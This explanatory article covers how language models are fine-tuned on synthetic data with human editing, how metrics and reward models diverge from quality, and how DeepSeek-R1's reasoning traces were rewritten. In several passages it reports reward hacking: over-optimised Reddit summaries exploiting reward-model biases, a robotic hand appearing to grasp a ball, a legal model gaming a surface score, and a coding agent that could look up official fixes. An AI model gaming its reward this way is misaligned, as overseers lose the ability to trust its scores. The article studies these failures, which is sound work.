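# Human editing of synthetic training data, and what reading a model's output shows that scores do not

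## How models are tuned on machine-written data, and where people step in

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. The pre-trained model can continue a passage but won't reliably answer a question or follow an instruction, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. People used to write most of those examples. Now other models write many of them, and people check, correct or rewrite some of the output.

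Synthetic data means training examples written wholly or partly by a model, so an answer that a model drafted and an editor half rewrote is still synthetic. Some writers also count the output of simulated environments, as Yan does in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*.

Meta stated in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that models had generated most of its data for this later stage of training. The fine-tuning data that NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) comes largely from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI, MiniMax and others, with DeepSeek's models writing the answers to about 3.7 million maths examples. A large pipeline for synthesising data is central to the tuning described in *Kimi K2* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained on a dataset that Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote and NVIDIA published, so EngGPT2 may have picked up habits from those models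 without anyone having chosen them. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. It beat same-sized models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests.

Price explains much of the use of machine-written data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human comparison of two answers at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. People are still involved, though. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that the training material includes synthetic data from other models, and that crowd workers choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave.

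### Three ways to train

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with a good response. The model assigns a probability to each token of that response, and training adjusts the model to raise those probabilities. It does this by reducing the training loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 and one it gave a 99% chance adds 0.01. Every token in the response counts, so the model learns from a needless apology in the first line just as it learns from a fact in the second.

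A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, which is a model trained on human or machine judgements to score outputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta sampled between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, used a reward model to select the best one, and fine-tuned on the selected responses. Meta repeated this for six rounds, using newer models to generate the responses each time.

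Pairs can also train the model directly, by a method called Direct Preference Optimization. The developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For each response *y*, let *r(y)* be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Training then minimises

−log σ( β × ( r(better) − r(worse) ) )

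where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Only the difference between the two responses enters. The loss can therefore fall while the better response itself becomes less likely, provided the worse one drops faster, and Meta added a second term to its loss partly to stop that.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example responses for the model to copy. The model attempts a task, usually several times, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal. Training then makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more likely. In one training stage described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model works on a code repository for up to 200 turns, and then hidden tests return a pass or a fail. A single pass or fail gives very little information about that much work, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the final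 reward "can sometimes wrongly reward or penalize" an attempt. NVIDIA also deleted the later history of each repository so that the model couldn't earn the reward by looking up the official fix. Doing so would have been reward hacking, which means earning a high reward or score without doing the task as intended.

### One round of tuning

Suppose a retailer wants a model to answer its customers' emails. Its staff start with the prompts, writing a few dozen emails like the ones that really arrive, including angry ones, and a model generates more like them. Yan describes an early method for this, Self-Instruct, from December 2022. It began with 175 tasks that people had written, showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, asked for more, and ended with 52,000 instructions.

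A model then drafts replies, and automatic filters remove the plainly bad ones. Self-Instruct dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the set, or that mentioned pictures, which the model couldn't handle. Filters have since become more elaborate. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA removed records in which a coding agent (a model that acts through tools) had finished its task in a way NVIDIA didn't want copied, such as editing code without ever running a test. NVIDIA also translated its safety examples into six languages, then used a program to translate each one back into English and discard those whose meaning had changed, around 10 to 15 per cent per language.

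Inspection comes next. People read and judge training examples, model outputs or transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did during a task). This is slow, so it usually covers a sample. One of Self-Instruct's creators read 200 examples and found that 92 per cent of the instructions made sense but only 54 per cent of the examples were valid in every part. The tuned model still followed instructions much better than the untuned one, so data with many errors can be useful, at least when the errors come in the right format. NVIDIA's staff spot-checked the translations with the highest and lowest scores to see whether the filter was removing real failures. That is a fair test of whether the filter scores good translations above bad ones, but it gives little information about the translations just above the cut-off, where one would expect most of the mistakes.

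After the reading and editing, the retailer trains the model, scores it, reads a batch of its new replies, and revises the data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records two such revisions. In early rounds the team saw too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its data, and wrote rules to remove or reduce them. The team found the other fault from benchmark scores, which fell after Meta kept only coding examples that an earlier Llama model had graded as perfect for correctness and style. The scores fell mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. Reading the remaining examples one at a time would probably not have revealed this, since each of them was fine. The team then revised the responses to some of the hardest problems until they passed the filter.

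### What a person can do to an example

Accepting or rejecting an example is the intervention that takes the least work. A rejection removes something bad but leaves no record of what was wrong with it. If the retailer's reader throws out every reply to an injured customer because they are all clumsy, the model has no example of how to write to one.

When an example has a label, a person can correct the label without changing the text, for instance by relabelling a negative review that a program had marked as positive. Kang, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthetic Text Data Inspection with Provenance Tracking*, built a tool for checking texts that a program had altered to make extra training data. The tool groups texts by the alteration that produced them and shows a language model's guess at each label. Its users identified three times as many correctly labelled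 texts in a sentiment task and four times as many in a hate speech task. None of its techniques alone removed the need to read the texts.

A human edit, meaning a change a person makes to a machine-written example before training, costs more and carries more information. Meta's annotators picked the better of two responses and then improved it, either by rewriting it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. For those prompts, the reward model trained on three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last, so it learned from the edits as well as the choices.

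The last option is to change the instructions used to generate the examples, rather than the examples themselves. In its later rounds, Meta added standing instructions on tone, style and formatting for the model writing the responses. Each instruction affects every example written after it, which makes this approach useful but risky. The same is true of the instructions given to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) revised its judge's prompt about 50 times, using an AI agent to propose changes and checking the results against human reviews. Agreement with the reviewers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But the score for the same prompt could vary by 0.13 between runs, so the team put little trust in any single score. They also read the judge's reasoning and rejected changes that gave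 "the right score for the wrong reason".

### What the numbers measure

A metric is any automatic number that people use to judge a model. Six kinds come up again and again.

| Metric | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | How probable the model finds the training responses | Whether those responses were any good |
| Overlap with a reference text | Words and phrases shared with a model answer | Good answers in other words, and wrong ones in nearly the same words |
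| Benchmark accuracy | Share of test questions or tasks with the right result | How the model got there, and how the answer reads |
| Reward-model score | A prediction of which outputs judges would prefer | Qualities the original judgements missed |
| LLM-judge win rate | Share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's response to a reference response | How much better it was, and whether a person would agree |
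| User ratings in A/B tests | Reactions of real users whom the developer splits between two versions | Why they reacted so, and what the people who gave no rating thought |

Benchmark scores can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. A researcher then found that the grader was marking down "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive set-up, the model scored 95 per cent. Anthropic's rule is to take no score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some transcripts.

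Two models often score the same training example differently. Meta rated its examples with a reward model and a prompted Llama model, found high rates of disagreement, and kept any example that either one marked as high quality. Training hard against any one such score also risks over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving.

How well LLM judges match people seems to depend a lot on the task. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team label 50 comparisons per task. On general helpfulness, the two people agreed 80 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72 and 76 per cent of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60 per cent of the time, less often than the judge agreed with either of them. The sample is small, but in this study the judge looks about as good as another person. Judges did worse in *Neurodata Without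 Boredom* (2026), where they rated the decisions that AI agents made while reusing neuroscience data. Without a reference solution, their ratings correlated with a human's at only about 0.25, compared with 0.607 between two humans. With the solution, the correlation rose to about 0.50. Developers also use LLM judges to supply reward signals and select synthetic training data, as the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out, so a judge's biases can end up in both the model and the score that is supposed to catch them.

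### Ten replies that pass

Intended behaviour is what the developers want the model to do, and a metric captures only part of it. For example, the retailer's tuned model might answer ten emails from people who want a refund for a faulty kettle, and all ten replies might pass the five-item checklist. In each case, the model confirmed who the customer was, the refund went through, and the reply names the amount, contains an apology and runs to fewer than 120 words.

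Someone from the support team reads the model's ten replies and would send seven. In one of the other three, the customer had asked when her money would arrive and whether to post the kettle back. The reply answers only the first question, so she'll have to write again. Another customer mentioned that his kettle had scalded his son, and he got an apology for "any inconvenience". The third was returning things his mother had ordered before she died, and the reply to him opens with "Great news!"

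The pass rate is 100 per cent, but only 70 per cent of the replies are fit to send. The retailer could add "answers every question" to the checklist and have an LLM judge apply it, which would probably catch the missed question about the kettle. The scalding injury is harder to catch, because nobody thinks to write a rule about injuries until they've read an email about one. That email should also have gone to whoever handles product safety. If the retailer adds all ten replies to its next round of training data because they passed, the model will learn to write "Great news!" too. Human readers can also miss problems, and a colleague might well have left "inconvenience" in the reply.

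An average score doesn't show how consistent a model is, even when every grade is right. A model that succeeds 75 per cent of the time may always solve three tasks in four and always fail the fourth, or it may solve any task three times out of four. Anthropic calculates that someone who needs the second kind of model to work three times in a row has about a 42 per cent chance of success (0.75 cubed).

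A model's average score can also stay nearly the same even when many of its results on individual tasks change. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which the language model Kimi-K3 prepared data to tune another model to repair software. Kimi-K3 first used one worked repair for each of 9,691 issues, and the tuned model solved 60 of 150 validation tasks. Then it allowed up to two repairs per issue and retrained from the same starting point, and the new version solved 63. Kimi-K3 kept this second version, which solved 20 tasks the first had failed and failed 17 the first had solved. Some of these 37 changes may be luck, since a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. But if the 17 new failures share a cause, the score doesn't show it, and someone would have to read the transcripts to find it.

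## Summaries trained against a score

Summarisation is a convenient task for comparing a score with a reader's judgement, because anyone can read a short post and judge its summary in a minute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train OpenAI models on people's preferences, and they also optimised for two metrics until the summaries got worse. Their models had between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and are far behind current ones, so the pattern matters more now than the exact win rates.

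People who post on Reddit often add a summary of a sentence or two, marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The team used 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, a narrow range meant to limit the effect of length. Hired labellers made about 65,000 choices between pairs of summaries. Each time, they read the post and chose the summary that would better convey it to someone who could see only the summary.

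In an earlier project, labellers had liked summaries that the researchers thought poor. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the labellers' choices against their own. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of pairs, and the researchers, who had defined what a good summary was, agreed with one another on 73 per cent. This disagreement limits the measured accuracy of any reward model trained on such choices.

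The team trained a reward model on the choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. Each summary earned the score minus a penalty:

reward = score − c × log( p(new) / p(start) )

Here p(new) and p(start) are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the summary, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The average of that logarithm over summaries written by the model in training is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more.

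This worked well with a suitable penalty. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters. Some of the gain came from the models having learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length took about five points off.

### Selecting for shared words

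ROUGE is an older metric that measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary. When labellers compared two summaries from a model trained only by imitation, ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred about 57 per cent of the time. For summaries from the model trained on preferences, that fell to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Those pairs were probably harder to judge, since labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71 to 60 per cent. The larger reward model's agreement with labellers fell from about 70 to 62 per cent but stayed above chance.

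Stiennon and colleagues also used each metric for best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries of a post and keeps the one that scores highest. Labellers judged the selected summaries for values of n up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries a little at first, but their quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then declined faster. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, so the selection alone caused the decline.

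### What the over-optimised summaries looked like

The reward model also failed when the team over-optimised against it. They used an early version to train a series of models with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and labellers compared the results with the posters' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked the summaries less while the reward model gave them higher predicted preference scores, and eventually those scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

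Readers can see the result without a metric. In one poster's summary, he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and later includes three question marks, an obscene insult and a "pls". The summary for a tenant whose landlord hadn't repaired the fridge is written in nearly the same way, with the delay "negatively effecting lease both financially and relationally". Almost every published example has the same parts, usually including somebody behaving stubbornly and a plea for help at the end. A person who saw only one might take it for a strange post, but the template is obvious when two or three are side by side.

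The team commented that these summaries "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". That seems generous for some of them. One poster complained that a replacement at work spent all day watching Netflix, but the over-optimised summary describes an employee putting off being replaced.

Tests of the later reward models suggest where the pleas may have come from. The team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the irrelevant question about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so only about a quarter of the time. Many Reddit posts do ask for advice, so a closing question is often right, and over-optimisation could turn a mild preference for one into a plea on every summary.

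Human edits exposed another bias, towards longer summaries, which training could exploit. Labellers made small improvements to existing summaries, and the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time. A separate group of people preferred it 84 per cent of the time, so the overall average hid the bias. When the edits made the summary shorter, though, the model scored the improved version higher only 63 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

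### Curves for the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation precisely takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, rather than summaries. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each small model, called the proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

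They measured how far the optimisation had gone by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. If *R* is the average gold score, set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The researchers fitted both values separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which is much better evidence than a close fit to data they already had. The second formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

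For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so we can calculate how many samples each distance takes. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, R = d − 0.25d². The slope is 1 − 0.5d, so quality peaks at d = 2.

| Samples per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | Quality gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
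| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, six samples give three quarters of the best possible gain, and losing all of it would take millions of samples. Best-of-n goes wrong slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning can drift much further, since each step starts from the model produced by the last. Gao and colleagues found that its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. By their formula, quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak than best-of-n when they compared the two at the same proxy score, so best-of-n isn't necessarily better just because it goes wrong more slowly.

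Larger proxies had smaller values of β and higher peaks. Larger models being tuned gained less from the optimisation because they started from a better position, but they didn't over-optimise more. This second finding is tentative because the researchers tried only two sizes.

### Why quality turns down

The general principle, Goodhart's law, is older than language models. It is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The law doesn't explain why a measure fails when it becomes a target, and at least three different things can go wrong.

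The simplest is noise in the metric. Suppose each score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves. Choosing a high score then means choosing partly for quality and partly for lucky errors:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but quality keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't produce the downward half of the curve.

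A metric can also omit a quality that people want, or reward something that merely correlates with it. For example, longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and the tuned model can then add length without adding information. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained on a score built from surface features of its answers. The score climbed from −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed near zero throughout training because the score had almost nothing to do with whether an answer was correct.

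The metric can also be wrong about outputs unlike those it was fitted to. Labellers had compared ordinary summaries and presumably never saw two in the style of the fridge example, so the reward model's scores for such summaries were extrapolations. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main reason for the fall in their experiment and interpreted β mostly as a measure of it, but they didn't test the causes separately.

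Later mathematical work makes the distinction between these causes less clear. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise alone can erase the gains from best-of-n when very large errors are common enough. The top score among thousands then usually belongs to a response with a huge error and is almost unrelated to that response's quality, so the average result falls back to that of a random pick. If the scores of bad responses are noisier than those of good ones, even bell-curve errors can make the result worse than a random pick.

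### What later work has changed

A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the same pattern of rising scores and falling quality across different training methods and model sizes. Support for the fitted curves has been more mixed.

The start of the curve also appears when people are the judges. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used sets of summaries that several people had rated. They treated one person's ratings as the metric and the others' as the true quality, then asked how much quality would improve if they gave more weight to the summaries the metric favoured. In the notation above, their formula for the gain is Ad + Bd², which has the same form as the best-of-n curve. They estimated A and B from 30 per cent of the summaries and predicted the gain on the rest. On one set, the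 average gain was 0.215 rating points at the greatest distance tested, and the prediction was off by 0.017.

This support is weaker than it looks, because most smooth curves have roughly that form over a short enough distance, and the greatest distance tested was shorter than the one produced by choosing the better of two samples. Choi and colleagues do not predict the effects of strong optimisation, where the damage happens. They also fine-tuned a model on preference pairs, using a second reward model in place of human judges, and got only about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same distance.

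Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that with M human or machine comparisons, the best achievable gain grows as √(log M), and the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows only as log M. They tested the claim about gain with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The √(log M) formula fit very well, although log M fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish sharply under either formula. By the √(log M) formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent.

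### Better reward models and early stopping

All this may show only what happens with weak reward models and developers who don't know when to stop. Some of the best recent evidence supports this objection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 responses. Performance clearly rose and then fell in only one of the 65 combinations, and it got worse from the first extra sample in three others. All four were in code generation.

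However, choosing the best of 32 is fairly mild optimisation. It corresponds to d ≈ 1.6, where the worked example is still rising. The same researchers took 256 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found no clear decline when the reward models saw both question and answer. When one reward model saw only the answer, in a different chat format, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was six percentage points lower at the best of 256. Hiding the question while keeping the usual format largely removed the decline, so the change of format may have caused much of it.

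A reward model that is more accurate on average may not be more accurate among the highest-scoring responses. When a reward model picks the best of 64 responses, about half of its picks come from the top 1 per cent of scores, which barely affects average accuracy. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that accuracy among the best responses determines the result. For creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that models usually reached higher quality when trained on the verdicts of LLM judges that answer directly than on those of judges that reason first.

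Developers can also keep retraining the reward model on fresh judgements of the latest outputs. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds should add βd log k to the final quality, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Simulations in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) showed a similar pattern. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

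None of this addresses a limit that Gao and colleagues acknowledge in their design. They defined the gold score as the truth, but human labels can be wrong about what people want. They cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted the human labels more accurately would have reproduced the labelers' mistake more closely.

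Early stopping can keep the best version a run produces, but it can't make that version better. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping sooner, with no measurable gain in quality at a given KL distance, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings. The reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so deciding when to stop requires other evidence. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that monitors separate evaluation scores, ends a run after several declines in a row and keeps the best saved version. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues set a limit on n using responses whose correctness they already knew. On the six combinations with the worst top scores, the limit raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over always choosing from 32 responses. The spread of the top scores alone did not predict where a limit would help. Stopping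 because the scores look suspicious can also lose real gains. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that selection can keep improving despite many extreme scores if correct answers dominate among them.

Tasks like summarisation have no answer key, so the separate evidence usually has to come from people or another model. Someone who read ten of the over-optimised Reddit summaries would have stopped that run at once, but a small decline is much harder to see. By the usual statistical formula, it takes roughly 1,500 comparisons for each version to tell one that people prefer 65 per cent of the time from one they prefer 60 per cent of the time.

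## DeepSeek-R1's correct but hard-to-read reasoning

Maths problems have an answer key, so a developer can reward a model for being right without asking for anyone's opinion. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. It became very good at competition maths, but people struggled to read its reasoning. DeepSeek then had annotators rewrite some of that reasoning and used the results in training a second model, R1. R1 was released on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), so it is an old model by now. Its training is still worth studying because DeepSeek described it in detail, while the developers of rival reasoning models kept theirs secret, as Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*.

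### Rewards for the answer and the format

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on any examples. They suspected that human solutions would limit the model, partly because people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that lead to a right answer.

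The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To check accuracy, a program compared the final answer with the correct one or ran the model's code against tests. To meet the format requirement, the model had to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. The team didn't use a reward model for these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit reward models in large training runs.

R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

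advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely. A correct attempt gets +1.7 whether it is in plain English or switches between English and Chinese, so this reward does not favor the readable one.

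It also doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. On a question with four options, blind guessing would get about four of the 16 attempts right.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 per cent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written a month after the release, gives 71.0 per cent instead of 77.9, so DeepSeek seems to have revised the figure later. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

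V3-Base had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed the two in one trace. A made-up example is "n is even, 所以 n² 能被 4 整除, so the remainder is 0". The maths is right, but someone who reads only one of the languages can't check it. After the trace, R1-Zero wrote only the final answer, with no explanation.

### From a few rewritten traces to thousands

DeepSeek's repair started with what it called cold-start data, a small set of examples that gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. The team made it roughly as follows:

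1. It collected thousands of varied reasoning problems, and R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each, with enough randomness that the solutions differed.
2. Programs kept the solutions that had a correct answer and a readable format, and discarded those that repeated themselves or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more natural, conversational style.
4. The team put these human edits into a prompt as examples, and a language model rewrote more traces in the same style.
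5. People checked the machine's versions for quality and consistency.

DeepSeek-V3, a chat model tuned from the same base, did some of the rewriting. Its instructions were to translate each trace into the question's language and write a short, clear solution to place after it. The prompt for the solution required V3 to stay faithful to the trace and add no new steps.

Guo and colleagues do not report how many traces the annotators rewrote, but a hypothetical example shows how a few edits can affect many outputs. Suppose the annotators rewrite 50 traces and the model rewrites 5,000 more, with three of the 50 as examples in each prompt. Each human-rewritten trace then appears in about 300 prompts. If most of the 50 begin with "Okay, so", most of the 5,000 probably will too, because a model that follows examples copies their quirks as well as their strengths. The final check may not catch this,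 because a reviewer looking for consistency has little reason to reject a phrase that appears everywhere.

DeepSeek published a prompt that works this way for very easy sums. It contains two worked examples, 5 + 4 and 1 + 2, and V3 used it to write short solutions to other simple problems. The examples set the length, layout and pronoun for this whole class of training data. The first trace begins "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4". The second solution opens with "Sure!", and some of the solutions V3 wrote from it presumably did too.

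The style then spread beyond the cold-start data. The team fine-tuned V3-Base on that data, trained the result with reinforcement learning, and used the new model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples. It kept only correct ones and filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, then fine-tuned the original V3-Base on all 800,000. None of the earlier model's parameters carried over, so the annotators could influence R1 only through the training text. The team also used these examples to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama.

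The team published three of these examples. The trace for a maths problem begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", the trace for a coding task "Okay, I need to create a Python class", and the trace for a poem "Okay, I need to help the user". Human editing may not fully explain why these openings are similar. For some of the non-reasoning examples, V3 wrote the traces, and the team's style rules asked for short paragraphs and a conversational tone. Annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

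DeepSeek puts the computing cost of creating its fine-tuning data at $10,000, out of a total of $294,000. This excludes the annotators' pay.

### The scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested three intermediate versions of R1. Dev1 was fine-tuned only on the cold-start data, and Dev2 also had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. For Dev3, DeepSeek started over and fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

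| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths competition) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths competition) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (coding contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
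| AlpacaEval 2.0 (LLM-judge win rate) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (LLM-judge score) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

AIME accuracy fell by 19 points from R1-Zero to Dev1, while IF-Eval rose by 25 and ArenaHard by 23. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in reasoning performance to the small size of the cold-start set.

Dev1 and R1-Zero were trained separately from V3-Base, so Dev1's lower AIME score doesn't mean that one model lost some of its skill. V3-Base scored 15.6 at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. Training on thousands of examples raised that score by about 43 points for Dev1, and 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning raised it by about 62 for R1-Zero. Dev1 had much less to learn from, so the size of its training set is a reasonable explanation for the gap.

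But the small size of the cold-start set doesn't explain everything. Dev1 was trained on the same set, and its coding rating was higher than R1-Zero's. R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on CNMO or GPQA, even though its training included the 800,000 examples. The rewriting itself may have hurt performance. The team concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", and rewriting a trace to sound like a person could remove some of what made it work. Training on a larger cold-start set, or on unedited traces, could help separate these explanations, but the team reports neither.

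The table can't isolate the effect of the human edits because the cold-start examples differ from R1-Zero's raw output in several ways. Programs selected the examples for correctness, people edited some, a model rewrote others, and V3 translated traces and added solutions. The table doesn't include a model trained on the same traces without the annotators' examples.

Another problem with the win rates is that the judge never saw the reasoning that the annotators had rewritten. On ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, DeepSeek showed it only what came after the trace, to limit any bias towards length. The judge compared each model's responses separately with those of a fixed baseline model. R1-Zero gave only bare answers, while Dev1 gave explanations, a habit it had learned from solutions that V3 wrote. Much of the 23-point gain could come from those solutions alone. The same may be true of IF-Eval, because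 a bare answer can hardly satisfy an instruction about length or layout. V3 itself scored 86.1 on IF-Eval and 85.5 on ArenaHard, so at this stage the repair mostly restored abilities that ordinary fine-tuning provides.

None of the 21 rows in DeepSeek's full table measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, although that was a large part of the reason for editing it. A better experiment would use three versions of the same traces: unedited, rewritten by a model from written style rules, and rewritten by a model from human examples. The team could then train V3-Base on each version and compare answer accuracy and how well readers followed the reasoning.

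### A reward for staying in one language

Cleaner examples were only part of the repair. DeepSeek also changed the reward signal:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If the question is in English and 40 of the 400 words in a trace are Chinese, the language reward is 0.9. The team added this reward directly to the others. When some attempts are right and others wrong, accuracy matters much more than language, since a right answer is worth 1 and those 40 words lower the reward by only 0.1.

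The language reward has much more influence on easy questions. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, and half get a language reward of 1.0 while the rest get 0.9. The standard deviation is only 0.05, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had been right and half wrong. A small difference in language therefore produces a full-strength training signal whenever the rest of the reward is the same for every attempt.

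The team tested the language reward on a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and not on R1 itself. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as reinforcement learning went on. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly worse. Guo and colleagues accept the lower coding scores because the reward matches human preferences and makes the output more readable. That is plausible, but they measured the proportion of words in one language, so a fluent English trace would score the maximum of 1 even if it made no sense.

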